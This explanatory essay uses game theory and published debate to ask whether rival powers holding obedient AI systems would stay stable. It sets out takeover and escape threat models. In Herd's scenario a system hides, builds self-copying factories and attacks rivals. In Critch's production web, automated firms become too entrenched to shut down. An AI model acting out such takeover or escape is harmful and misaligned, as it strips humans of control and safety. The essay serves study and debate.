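# Would Many Aligned AI Systems Serving Rival Powers Form a Stable World?

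## The question and the ideas it rests on

Most AI safety research is about the technical problem of building a powerful AI system that does what its makers want. Solving that problem would leave a political one, because several states and companies would each have a powerful system that obeys them and would still be rivals.

Suppose four rival powers each have an AI system that faithfully follows its instructions and can run a laboratory, a hacking operation or a weapons programme better than any human staff could. Two of the powers are large states that distrust each other. The third is a smaller state that has a border dispute with one of them, and the fourth is a company that does business in all three countries and in practice answers to its founders. One of the large states then learns from its system that in about eight months the other will probably have a weapon that no existing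 defence can stop. Its leaders can wait, negotiate, build the same weapon or strike first. The other three powers face versions of the same choice, and all four know it. People who have thought about such a world disagree about whether it would be stable.

### Whom the systems obey

A *principal* is the person, firm or state whose wishes an AI system exists to carry out. A *power* is a principal together with the AI systems and other resources it commands. The systems considered here are *intent-aligned*, or "aligned" for short. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. This definition concerns motive, not ability, so an assistant that buys apples for a boss who actually prefers oranges is still aligned if it thought the boss liked apples. A system that mistakes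 a rival's military exercise for the start of an invasion and advises its principal to shoot is also still aligned, so alignment in this sense does not rule out a war by mistake.

Intent alignment also doesn't make a system well disposed to anyone except its principal. If the principal wants an attack, the system will try to make it succeed. Builders could instead aim for an AI that pursues everyone's good, and such a system might refuse an order to attack. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* bases its argument on this difference. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and x-risk is the risk of extinction or a comparably final disaster.) The essay argues that the danger is much higher with systems that serve their owners than with systems that serve values a society has chosen democratically, and that solving intent alignment first may even increase the danger.

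Obedient AI systems may well be built first. Herd (2024) gives two reasons in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*: the people who run AI projects like power and prefer their own values to the average of humanity's, and a system that follows instructions is probably easier to build. Herd adds that the second reason need not be very good, because the people in charge will use it as an excuse to do what they already wanted.

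A *multipolar world* is one in which several powers hold advanced AI and none can impose its will on all the others. Scholars of international politics usually use "multipolar" for three or more great powers and "bipolar" for two. Writers on AI use the word more loosely. Raemon and Dakara, for example, define it in *Multipolar Scenarios* as the case where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

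The opposite is a *singleton*, a single decision-making body with no effective rival. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005), it can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine would qualify. Bostrom also counts a self-enforcing moral code that everyone follows, provided it is detailed enough to coordinate the whole world. This blurs the line between the two kinds of world, because if the four rivals signed a treaty so well policed that nobody could break it, they would have gone some way towards founding a singleton.

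According to Bostrom, the advantage of a singleton is that it could solve problems that many independent powers may be unable to solve, such as arms races. But unlike a bad state today, a bad singleton would have no neighbours that could overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees, and it might last forever. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form.

### Who holds advanced AI in late 2026

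In December 2026 two states are well ahead of the rest, and the systems belong mostly to companies. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, describes AI as a contest between the United States, which had about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing-cluster performance in May 2025, and China, which had 15 per cent; the largest sources of innovation are three American firms, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A firm and its government can want different things from the same system, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did in their dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons. How far the followers lag depends on what one measures. In May, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of findings from a research group that tracks AI progress, put the best models that anyone can download four months behind the best closed ones on average. In October the lag in hacking ability was six to seven months,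 and a Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, led the downloadable group. Press accounts of the Chinese laboratories differ. In September Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, credited them with catching up through efficiency, and the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the difference in performance at a record low of about 3 per cent. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, point out that part of China's capability comes from the United States, for instance through smuggled chips or training on the outputs of American models, so today's lag is a poor guide to what would happen if the leader slowed down. None of these systems yet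 fits the assumption of reliable obedience, because today's models are imperfectly aligned and sometimes act against their principals' wishes.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Disputes about whether a multipolar world would be stable often combine claims that can be true or false independently. Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, a 1964 article on the balance of power, included three conditions in their definition of stability: no nation becomes dominant, most members of the system survive, and large-scale war does not occur. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989), who built a game theory of states with no authority above them, used a narrower definition, in which a system is stable when no state faces the possible loss of its sovereignty. They distinguished this from a more demanding condition, "resource stability", under which the distribution of wealth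 and power shifts only because some economies do better than others.

For powers armed with advanced AI, three meanings matter:

- **Survival:** no power is eliminated.
- **Peace:** no major war breaks out.
- **Safety from a lone defector:** no single power can cause a catastrophe by breaking a restraint that the others keep.

Survival doesn't require peace, since all four rivals could still exist at the end of the century even if the two large states fought a ruinous war every decade and traded provinces. The rivals could also stay at peace while one of them disappeared, if the large states agreed to divide the small one and it gave in without a fight. Something close to this happened to Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria had completely divided among themselves by 1795 without going to war with one another over it.

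Writers on AI worry most about a world with survival and peace but no safety from a lone defector. Suppose that the four powers have lived quietly side by side for years, but each could at any time release an engineered disease that nobody can stop. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of doing so, through malice, panic or a change of leader. The chance that fifty years pass without a release is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. With two such powers it would be 37 per cent. This difference suggests why the number of holders matters so much. For most of those fifty years an observer would have called the world stable, and it would have been in the first two senses, survival and peace. Herd observes that the world has survived its nuclear standoff so far, but with only nine participants.

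### Why the answer matters

If a world of many aligned AI systems tends to collapse, solving alignment is not enough, and whoever first builds an aligned system has an argument for stopping everyone else from building one. If such a world tends to be stable, trying to stop them would be a needless and very dangerous grab for power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, argued for the first view in 2022. He reasoned that the knowledge of how to build AI keeps spreading and the chips are everywhere, so a leader's monopoly on world-destroying systems would last perhaps a couple of years before a handful of others had them too. Restraint by the strongest actors would only buy time, because weaker and weaker ones would become able to build the same systems. Building a modest, safe system wouldn't help either, because it wouldn't stop the next laboratory from building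 a dangerous one. He concluded that the first holders of an aligned AI must use it for a *pivotal act*, one large action that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. His usual example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI. He uses it as a rough gauge of how much power a pivotal act would take and does not propose doing it.

Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, answers that the idea of a pivotal act is misguided. Aligned systems can reduce the danger by advancing alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly what unaligned AI would do, and by using up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI would need for explosive growth. This free energy consists of resources open for a newcomer to seize, such as poorly defended computers or easy profits. No single step has to be decisive. In this alternative, which we will call *gradual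 strengthening*, many holders of aligned AI steadily make the world harder to attack. Christiano also objects that a pivotal act would require a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals together. A laboratory with enough force to restrict the world's computers could also dictate a new world order, and existing states would correctly see it as a threat to their survival.

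Christiano acknowledges in the essay that he states these disagreements mostly without argument. They depend on his forecast that AI will improve gradually, so that slightly weaker systems will already have transformed research and defence by the time any system could overwhelm humanity. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps, which would leave defenders no time to benefit from weaker systems first.

Both were also thinking mainly of AI that nobody controls. If every builder succeeds at alignment, that danger goes away, and the case for a pivotal act must rest on a different one. Herd describes such a danger, in which a principal orders an obedient system to hide, improve itself and take over. After discussing the essay with readers, Herd concluded that the first groups to control such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread. Yet Herd expects the available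 means to be unimpressive, mainly hacking into rival projects and then monitoring for new ones, and grants that the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. Herd has some hope for a version in which a small group of holders with similar values acts together instead.

### Two games

Much of the later argument uses some game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is the *equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Even a bad outcome such as permanent war can be an equilibrium, if each side would do worse by laying down its arms first.

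Take two powers, A and B, that have agreed not to build some weapon. Each can restrain itself or *defect*, which means breaking the shared restraint in order to gain at the other's expense. In the *prisoner's dilemma* the payoffs look like this, with A's number first and higher numbers better:

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

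If B restrains, A gets 4 by defecting and 3 by restraining. If B defects, A gets 2 by defecting and 1 by restraining. A does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is the bottom right corner, where both defect. Each then gets 2, though each would have got 3 if both had restrained.

The powers can sustain restraint if the game repeats. Suppose each round is followed by another with probability *d*, and each side restrains itself until the other defects, then defects forever. Steady restraint is worth 3/(1 − *d*) to each power. A defector gets 4 once and 2 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Restraint is at least as good when *d* is one half or more. It depends entirely on the threat of future punishment, which fails if one move can end the game.

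The *assurance game*, also called the *stag hunt*, differs only in that each power prefers mutual restraint to getting ahead alone, so the 3 and the 4 change places.

| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The second name comes from a story about hunters who can bring down a stag if they all keep to their posts, but any one of them can leave and catch a hare. There are two equilibria this time, since A does best to restrain if B restrains and to defect if B defects. What A should do therefore depends on how far it trusts B. If B restrains with probability *p*, restraint earns A 1 + 3*p* on average and defection earns 2 + *p*, so restraint is better only when *p* is above one half.

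That threshold rises quickly with the stakes. If a power that restrains itself alone faces ruin, with a payoff of −7 instead of 1, A needs to be more than 90 per cent sure that B will also restrain itself. With three rivals, any one of which could ruin it, A needs to be about 97 per cent sure of each, if their choices are independent. All four powers could therefore prefer peace and still fail to get it.

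Herd describes a world of many AI-holding powers as a many-player prisoner's dilemma played only once, arguing that whoever attacks first probably wins. Whether this is the right game depends partly on the technology, which sets the odds of a successful first strike, and partly on what the principals want. Those who would rather rule than share have the payoffs in the first table, while those who mostly want to be left alone have the payoffs in the second. When one of each kind meet, both defect, because the would-be ruler defects whatever the other does and the other's best reply is to defect too. With the numbers in the second table, the peaceful power will defect even if it only thinks it more likely than not that its rival wants to rule.

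## Why obedience to a principal does not bring cooperation between principals

Suppose A and B each hand the choice in the prisoner's dilemma to an AI system with exactly the same goals as its principal. The payoffs do not change, so each system defects, as its principal would have. Neither system has disobeyed or made a mistake, but each principal gets 2 instead of the 3 that mutual restraint would have brought.

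Less loyal systems would have served both principals better. If each system maximized the sum of the two principals' payoffs, mutual restraint would score 6, a lone defection 5 and mutual defection 4. Each system would then restrain itself whatever the other did, and each principal would get 3. But A has no reason to build such an impartial system on its own. If B's system were loyal to B, it would defect while A's restrained itself, and A would get 1 while B got 4. Two loyal systems would bring each principal 2, so the choice of which kind to build has the same payoff table as the original dilemma.

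### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) gives a general model of such situations. A *delegation game* has several principals and one AI agent for each. Only the agents act, and their actions have two sets of payoffs, one for what the agents want and one for what the principals want. There is a control problem when an agent fails to do what its principal wants, and a cooperation problem when the agents reach a poor result even though each is serving its own principal.

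In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between the autobahn and a beachfront road. A car's payoff is 6 for the autobahn and 2 for the beachfront. If both choose the same road, congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront.

| | Second car: autobahn | Second car: beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| **First car: autobahn** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car: beachfront** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

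It is a control problem if a car takes the autobahn when its passenger would rather look at the sea. But even if both passengers want exactly what their cars want, the autobahn is the better choice for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and the average payoff is 3. They could have averaged 4 by taking turns on the autobahn. They could not both get 6, because that would require each to have the autobahn to itself.

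Sourbut and colleagues measure four properties, two of single agents and two of the group. *Individual alignment* compares an agent's preferences with its principal's. Multiplying all of someone's payoffs by ten doesn't change what they prefer, so the researchers put both sets of payoffs on a common scale before measuring the distance between them. The score is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite. *Individual capability* is the share of the available payoff that an agent secures, given what the others do. When the other car is on the beachfront, a car that picks its road by tossing a coin gets either 6 or 0, so it averages 3 and scores 0.5.

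*Collective alignment* measures how nearly the agents want the same thing. *Collective capability* measures how well they work together despite their differences, through communication, commitments, norms or institutions. It runs from 0 at the worst equilibrium to 1 at the best average the agents could achieve. For the cars, these averages are 3 and 4, so cars that take turns on half the days and jam the autobahn on the rest average 3.5 and score 0.5.

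Sourbut and colleagues proved that any one of the four scores can take any value while the other three stay fixed. Knowing that every agent is perfectly obedient therefore tells us nothing about how well the agents cooperate. They also derived an upper limit on the principals' loss, meaning how far the average payoff falls below the best achievable one. In general the limit includes separate terms for misalignment and for the agents' individual mistakes. When the agents make no mistakes and their payoffs simply are their principals' payoffs, those terms vanish and this is left:

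loss ≤ (1 − collective capability) × (best achievable average − average in the worst equilibrium)

For the cars, the second bracket is 4 − 3, so the passengers lose at most 1. In other games the loss can be far larger. Sourbut and colleagues proved that two perfectly aligned and individually flawless agents can lose almost everything in a game with only one equilibrium. Suppose each side gets 99 if both show restraint and 1 if both defect, and that if only one defects, it gets 100 and the other gets 0. Defecting gains one point whatever the other side does, so both agents defect, and each principal gets 1 instead of 99.

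The paper also reports simulations on small random games, which raised one score at a time while holding the others at 0.9. The principals did better as each score rose. Alignment mattered more than capability, which the paper attributes to the ease of coordinating in small games. This is weak evidence about rival states, because random payoffs seldom set the players against each other as sharply as an arms race does.

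They add in a footnote that in a true prisoner's dilemma there is nothing to do but defect. Agents with better cooperative abilities would avoid facing one, for example by making binding promises that change the payoffs. Whether AI could do that for rival powers is a separate question from whether it obeys them.

### Reasonable agents that still collide

Agents may fail to cooperate even when their principals want them to. Clifton (2020), in *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, assumes that each agent's goal perfectly captures what its principal values and describes two remaining obstacles. Agents may aim at different equilibria of the same game, or they may start from different beliefs about each other.

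Clifton illustrates the first with an uneven version of *chicken*, the game in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. If the first player stands firm and the second gives way, the first gets 5 and the second gets −1. If the second stands firm and the first gives way, the first gets −1.5 and the second gets 2. If both stand firm, the result is disaster. When the players repeat this game forever, it has a huge number of equilibria. Any achievable long-run division of payoffs can be an equilibrium as long as each player gets at least what it could secure alone, because the threat of a long punishment keeps both to the arrangement.

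One fair arrangement is to take turns, which gives the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5. Another is to equalise their payoffs by letting the second player win twelve rounds for every seven that the first player wins, which gives each an average of about 0.9. If the first player's agent takes turns and the second player's agent equalises, then in every 38 rounds the first agent's rule assigns it 19 wins and the second agent's rule assigns it 24. These add up to 43, so both agents will stand firm in at least five of the rounds. Each will then treat the other as a cheat and begin the punishment that its own rule prescribes. Each agent would do well against a copy of itself, so a developer who tested it only against copies would not find the fault.

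Agreeing on what is fair is hardest between unequal parties. According to *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), all impartial standards of fairness recommend the same equilibria when the players' positions are symmetric, but reasonable standards can conflict when they are not. Rival powers are rarely in symmetric positions. If a large state and a small one claim the same seabed, they could divide it equally, by population, or by length of coast, and an honest adviser could defend any of the three.

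The second obstacle concerns *priors*, the beliefs an agent holds before it sees the evidence in a particular case. Clifton imagines a threatener that demands resources and may have bound itself to carry out its threat if the target refuses. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if attacked. It should give in only if it thinks the threat is more than 20 per cent likely to be real. Suppose it puts that likelihood at 10 per cent, but the threatener believes the target puts it at 30 per cent. The threatener expects to succeed, so it binds itself and makes the threat. The target refuses and the attack follows, which is the worst result for both.

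A shared prior would have prevented the attack. If both sides had started from 30 per cent, the target would have paid. If both had started from 10 per cent, the threatener would have known the threat would fail and would not have made it. Agents can't reach a shared prior just by averaging the beliefs they report, because a target gains by pretending to find the threat less credible than it does. An obedient agent would do this on its principal's behalf. Clifton suggests principals agree in advance on a standard for judging beliefs against data that both sides can see.

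Clifton suggests that the principals could choose an equilibrium by building a single agent together, coordinating the designs of their separate agents, or at least agreeing on a bargaining procedure for the most dangerous encounters. This should be easier than escaping a prisoner's dilemma because both sides want to avoid a collision. But each side also prefers the standard of fairness that favours it, and the rivals have to agree before their systems meet.

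### Harm that no principal chose

In all these cases, we can identify the parties whose choices conflict. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes disasters that are harder to trace to anyone. A *robust agent-agnostic process* is one that tends to run its course no matter which agents carry out the steps. Critch's example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front. Someone who wants to keep one friend away from the restaurant may find it easier to change the whole group's mind than to persuade that friend alone.

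The main example is a story Critch calls the *production web*. It begins with software that studies a company's accounts and messages and recommends decisions. Managers find that it can run their staff directly. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so the software spreads through nearly every industry and replaces even some chief executives. The most automated companies, in fields such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with one another and with robotic factories, until together they need nothing from outside. One of them develops software that can do engineering work, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years machines do almost all the work at most of these companies, and the staff have left with generous retirement packages.

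Goods are now cheap and plentiful, so few people object. The companies find human-run banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves regulators without a paper trail. Competition law addresses harm to consumers, and consumers are doing very well. Even the companies' boards can no longer tell whether the companies are serving people or only keeping them content. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, the factories are too well defended and too necessary to shut down. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

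Critch then changes the details. In one version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In another, the banks automate and keep up, and governments demand detailed reports. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose influence. Every version ends the same way because competitive pressure to produce drives them all. Critch concludes that aligning or shutting down a particular system or company may not be enough to stop such a process.

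As told, however, the story doesn't quite fit a world of aligned systems. Its companies pursue production for its own sake, because their real goals lie in "large and opaque networks of parameters" left over from training. A system loyal to its shareholders would pay them, and would warn them if the air was running out. Competition also doesn't obviously force a company or country to abandon its people, since keeping them alive may cost very little. Suppose one economy reinvests 99 per cent of its income and another reinvests 95 per cent at the same rate of return. When the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second will have grown about 6,900-fold. The second will have lost less than a third of its size relative to the first, assuming that the richer power does not use its lead to seize what the other has.

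The scenario would have to run differently if the systems were loyal. At first each board meets often with its automated chief executive, but the meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system warns that its decisions will drift from what the board would have chosen, and the board accepts this because its competitors have already done the same. Every board wishes they would all stop, but none wants to stop alone. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and it is a believable account of how companies might lose some control they would have liked to keep. It is much less believable as an account of extinction, because a loyal system that foresaw its owners' deaths would know without asking that they objected.

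*Gradual disempowerment* is a broader version of the worry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) recounts that Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term in 2025 as a contrast to a sudden loss of control. They argue that economies, states and cultures have served people largely because they needed people. A government that depends on its citizens' work and taxes has a reason to keep them healthy and fairly content, but that reason weakens once machines do the work. In the past, a cultural movement that taught its followers to stop working or having children weakened itself, but machines could keep a society productive however harmful its beliefs were to people. Institutions that kept putting people first would lose ground to those that did not.

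### Could the principals order a halt?

Davidson objects in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that principals who saw this happening would tell their systems to stop. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, and a few dozen people control them. If alignment is solved, these people can have truthful advisers of superhuman intelligence, who will warn them that they are heading for disaster. Stable cooperation is possible in a repeated game with so few players, and AI can help them coordinate. Humans also have some economic protection, because owners of capital will still receive income from it when wages disappear, and governments can tax what AI systems earn. Davidson guesses that a world where alignment succeeds and every human still loses power is about ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

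A power can order its own AI system to stop doing harm, but not a rival's. Suppose A and B are rival powers whose AI systems run their factories. If only A's factories are poisoning a river, A can solve the problem by ordering its system to shut them. If B's factories are poisoning the river too, shutting A's alone leaves A poorer and still short of clean water. A must still persuade, pay or threaten B to shut its factories.

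Davidson's point about repeated play is strong when the harm is slow, because restraint can last only while another round is likely enough. A production web would take years to grow, and rivals could watch it and respond. In Critch's *flash war*, the harm is sudden. Two countries use AI to watch for attacks, and each promises to annihilate the other if it detects one. One country's system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. In one version the machines retaliate by themselves, and in another people give the order because the system has misinformed them. There is no later round to correct the mistake in, and the people who could have ordered a halt do not know they should.

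The objection also assumes that principals want the truth. Trying to make the best case for the other side, Davidson imagines about twenty leading AI companies across several blocs, and a public that increasingly prefers flattering systems to truthful ones and adopts ideologies that excuse what it is already doing. The scenario relies on AI systems with some preferences of their own, so not all of it applies to a world of full alignment. But a perfectly obedient system could still leave its principal ignorant if the principal wanted that.

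Some principals may also have less freedom to stop than their titles suggest. A chief executive who slows the company down can lose the job to someone who won't, and a system that answers to the company will then obey the successor. In Britain the government acts in the King's name, but the King does not decide what it does. Leaders of highly automated states might end up in a similar position, although a loyal adviser could warn them while they still had the power to prevent it.

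The objection therefore works well against the story in which a few well-informed principals drift slowly to their deaths. It is weaker when conflicts are fast or there are many principals. It also gives little reason to think everyone else would be safe. Davidson thinks these pressures are more likely to concentrate power among a small number of capital owners, executives and officials. These people could order their systems to stop whatever threatened them, but would have much less reason to stop something that harmed only people with no AI systems of their own.

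## The case for collapse and the case for balance

A principal cannot order a rival's system to stand down, so it has to consider the chance that the rival will order an attack. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, Herd argues that in a world of many obedient systems somebody eventually will. The argument has five steps:

1. The first very powerful AI systems will follow their owners' orders.
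2. No early holder will stop others from building such systems.
3. Systems that can improve themselves will therefore spread to more and more holders.
4. Whoever attacks first will probably win.
5. So someone attacks, and the result is human extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Herd grants that this is not inevitable but finds it frighteningly likely. The claim that no early holder will act depends on AI improving fairly slowly. A system that became vastly superhuman overnight might be able to destroy every rival's chips with microscopic machines. The owners of a system only somewhat ahead would have weaker means and might not dare to use them. A government would be more willing to try than a company, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a nuclear war. According to *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, even a plan to burn the world's chips will frighten other laboratories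 into rushing to carry out their own version first.

Herd thinks the first attacker would probably win because it could go around its rivals' defences. Its AI system would hide, build self-copying factories, and use them to become more intelligent and develop new weapons until one was good enough. Herd's examples include explosive drones aimed at the people who control rival systems, faked messages that set off nuclear launches, and asteroids steered towards the Earth. Herd argues that setting off an explosion by surprise is easier than stopping one. Herd also cites a similar argument by Eli Tyre, which holds only if wars favour the attacker or the more intelligent side, and the decisive weapons are cheap or easy to hide.

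These steps are in some tension. If a first attack would probably succeed, the first holder could use one to stop everyone else, and there would be no later holders. If it would probably fail, later holders have less reason to try. Herd's argument works only if an attack is too hard or too frightening for the first holder but attractive to a later one. That is possible, because the boldest of many holders is likely to be bolder than the first, and later holders will have better systems, although their rivals will too.

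Herd later conceded that people could survive a world in which a few governments control a handful of superintelligent systems, but did not expect this to last indefinitely unless the systems invented ways of cooperating that no human has yet thought of. Herd hopes the first leaders to see the danger will declare a worldwide halt to further development, share the benefits of their AI widely and use it to enforce the halt. They would then have their obedient systems help design an AI with good values of its own, and put it in charge before someone ruthless takes control, replacing the multipolar world with a singleton.

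This concession does not fit the game that Herd describes. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, defection is every player's best choice however many players there are, so a few powers should attack as readily as many. If a few powers would hold back for years, their situation is probably not a one-time prisoner's dilemma.

### When striking first pays

Suppose powers A and B share a prize worth 100, and each gets 50 in peace. If either attacks, the fight costs each of them 20, and the winner takes the whole prize. A power that attacks while the other waits wins with probability *p*. If both attack at once, each has an even chance. The average payoffs, with A's first, are:

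| | B waits | B strikes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 50, 50 | 80 − 100*p*, 100*p* − 20 |
| **A strikes** | 100*p* − 20, 80 − 100*p* | 30, 30 |

If B waits, A gets 50 by waiting and 100*p* − 20 by striking, so striking is better only when *p* is above 0.7. If B strikes, A gets 80 − 100*p* by waiting and 30 by striking, so striking is better when *p* is above 0.5. B's choices are the same, so the game depends on *p*:

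- **Below 0.5**, waiting is best whatever the rival does.
- **Between 0.5 and 0.7**, this is an assurance game. Each power does best to wait if the other waits and to strike if the other strikes.
- **Above 0.7**, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Striking is best whatever the rival does, although both powers end up with 30 when they could have had 50.

Herd's premise that the first attacker probably wins means only that *p* is above 0.5, which is not enough to create a prisoner's dilemma. At a *p* of 0.6, the premise is true, but both powers can remain at peace if each thinks the other is more than 50 per cent likely to wait. The confidence each needs rises with *p*, to more than 75 per cent at 0.65 and more than 95 per cent at 0.69. Above 0.7, A would gain by attacking even a rival that it knew to be peaceful.

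The gap between 0.5 and 0.7 comes from the damage each side suffers by fighting, which equals a fifth of the prize. If that damage were only 5, the prisoner's dilemma would begin at 0.55. If it were 50 or more, there would be no prisoner's dilemma at any value of *p*, because even certain victory would leave a side no better off than peace. A weapon that allows victory with little damage to either side could therefore be more destabilising than one that also ruins the victor.

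A long future helps to keep the peace in a repeated game, but it can make attack more tempting when one war settles everything. Suppose the prize yields 100 every year, a war does its damage only once, and each power values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Half the income forever is then worth 500 and all of it is worth 1,000, while the damage from war is still 20. Striking a peaceful rival is therefore the better choice when *p*, the attacker's chance of winning, is above 0.52.

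The principals' wishes also matter. The calculations so far assume that half the prize is worth exactly half as much as all of it, but many people who controlled half the world's wealth would gain very little from the other half. If A values half the prize at 90, it would not attack a peaceful rival at any value of *p*, and would strike only if it feared that B was about to. A would-be ruler who values half the prize at only 20 would attack a peaceful rival whenever *p* was above 0.4, even at slightly worse than even odds. Herd warns about such people, saying that vicious principals may attack while better ones hope for peace.

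With four powers, each gets 25 in peace, so attacking is worthwhile if the chance of defeating all three rivals is above 45 per cent. If one weapon would defeat them all together, that threshold is lower than before. If the attacker had to defeat each of them separately, it would need about a 77 per cent chance against each one. Having more powers is therefore more dangerous if one attack can defeat every rival, but may be safer if each must be defeated separately.

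All of these thresholds depend on what the principals believe, and those beliefs could be wrong. Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* argues that the expectation of an AI takeover could itself cause a catastrophe, because several armed states can already start a very destructive war. A state that thought a rival would soon be able to conquer it might attack first, even if the rival's project was going to fail.

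### Relative power

Barak (2025) argues in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* that the world can contain a dangerous superintelligence as long as stronger ones oppose it. The damage a hostile agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's, not on its absolute power. North Korea is thought to have more than 50 nuclear bombs at least as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. With its present forces, it might have ruled the world 200 years ago. Today it is isolated and ranks 178th in income per person.

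As a rough approximation, Barak measures intelligence by computing power and divides it among attackers, defenders and people going about ordinary business. Order survives now because the world spends far more on police, armies and other protection than criminals, terrorists and rogue states spend on attack. AI will make both sides more effective, though perhaps not equally. Defenders might therefore need a bigger advantage than they have now, but Barak sees no reason why they would need an infinite one. Very large attacks may also become disproportionately difficult, since killing a thousand people in one attack is much harder than killing the same number in many small ones. Attackers are also not always held back by a lack of intelligence. Barak suggests that the attackers at Pearl Harbor and on 11 September 2001 might have called off their plans if they had foreseen the results better.

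Barak also rejects Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that civilisation will by default suffer devastation once technology reaches a certain level. If aligned systems have most of the computing power, Barak expects them to discover each dangerous technology first, which would give governments time to prepare. Governments can also act faster than Bostrom assumed, as they did when they imposed severe restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic.

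One reader replied that advanced AI might compress a century of technological progress into five years. Many of the new technologies would be lethal, and the defenders would need to counter each in time. A defence might be possible in principle but beyond their abilities at the time, just as nobody in 1825 could have deflected an asteroid. If there were ten such technologies, and the defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of coping with each, the chance of surviving all ten would be only about 60 per cent. Barak answered that the defenders would need an overwhelming advantage, like that of the United States over North Korea, and not a balance like the nuclear one between the United States and Russia.

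This answer limits the argument considerably. Barak was writing about a minority of hostile systems in a world where the other systems mostly keep order. Major rivals are closer to the case of the United States and Russia, which he sets aside. By Segal's figures for May 2025, the United States had five times China's share of the world's AI computing power, a large lead but perhaps not an overwhelming one. The United States is also one of the rivals. If the strongest power attacks, everyone else has to defend against it, and they may not be strong enough.

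An attacker weaker than the rest of the world combined may not have to fight all of it. Among four equally strong powers, an attacker is outnumbered three to one only if the other three act together. One might stay neutral, and another might hope to share the spoils. Barak's argument therefore gives much better reason to expect safety from a small reckless actor than peace among the great powers.

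### Openings and copied strategies

Herd's attacker starts small and grows in secret until it can defeat everyone. It will have little room to grow if other people's aligned systems have already used up what Christiano calls "free energy", the openings that a newcomer could exploit. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano also denies that there is a special threshold at which AI becomes "smart enough to improve itself". He thinks self-improvement will probably look like ordinary research and get better gradually. He adds that a secret takeover by an AI developer would be much harder than Yudkowsky supposes, and that governments would respond strongly.

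A project with 1 per cent of the world's AI capacity will still have 1 per cent next year if it grows at the same rate as the rest. Even with the extraordinary advantage of doubling every six months while everyone else doubles every year, it would need between six and seven years to match the rest of the world combined. If it doubled every week, it would need less than two months. Herd's argument requires doubling times closer to weeks, or a weapon that would let a much weaker project win.

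Rival powers would also compete for the openings that a small, hidden newcomer could use to attack. If one power secures its own computers and buys up the world's spare chips, it leaves less for the newcomer, but the other large powers may see its growing strength as a threat, which can bring them closer to war.

Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gives a more general argument for balance. Its name comes from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could make any opening move and then follow that strategy as if playing second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy.

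Christiano applies the idea of copying to AI, under the assumption that a group of people could gain as much influence over the future as an unaligned AI with similar resources. If the unaligned AI controls 1 per cent of the world's resources, everyone else could divide into 99 groups of the same size and copy its methods. Together they should then end up with about 99 per cent of the influence on average. They don't need to know yet how they want to use that influence. They only need their AI systems to gain flexible kinds of influence, such as money and security, and leave them in control of it.

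Christiano describes several ways this could fail. If people cannot solve alignment, an unaligned AI will benefit from its own thinking, which people cannot safely use. That problem does not arise if every power's AI is aligned, but other problems remain. People are physically fragile, so an AI could threaten to kill them by means that would not harm it, and they would have no equivalent threat. People may also care less than the AI about the distant future and spend resources that it would invest. Some may hand their resources to a system because doing so seems like a good idea at the time.

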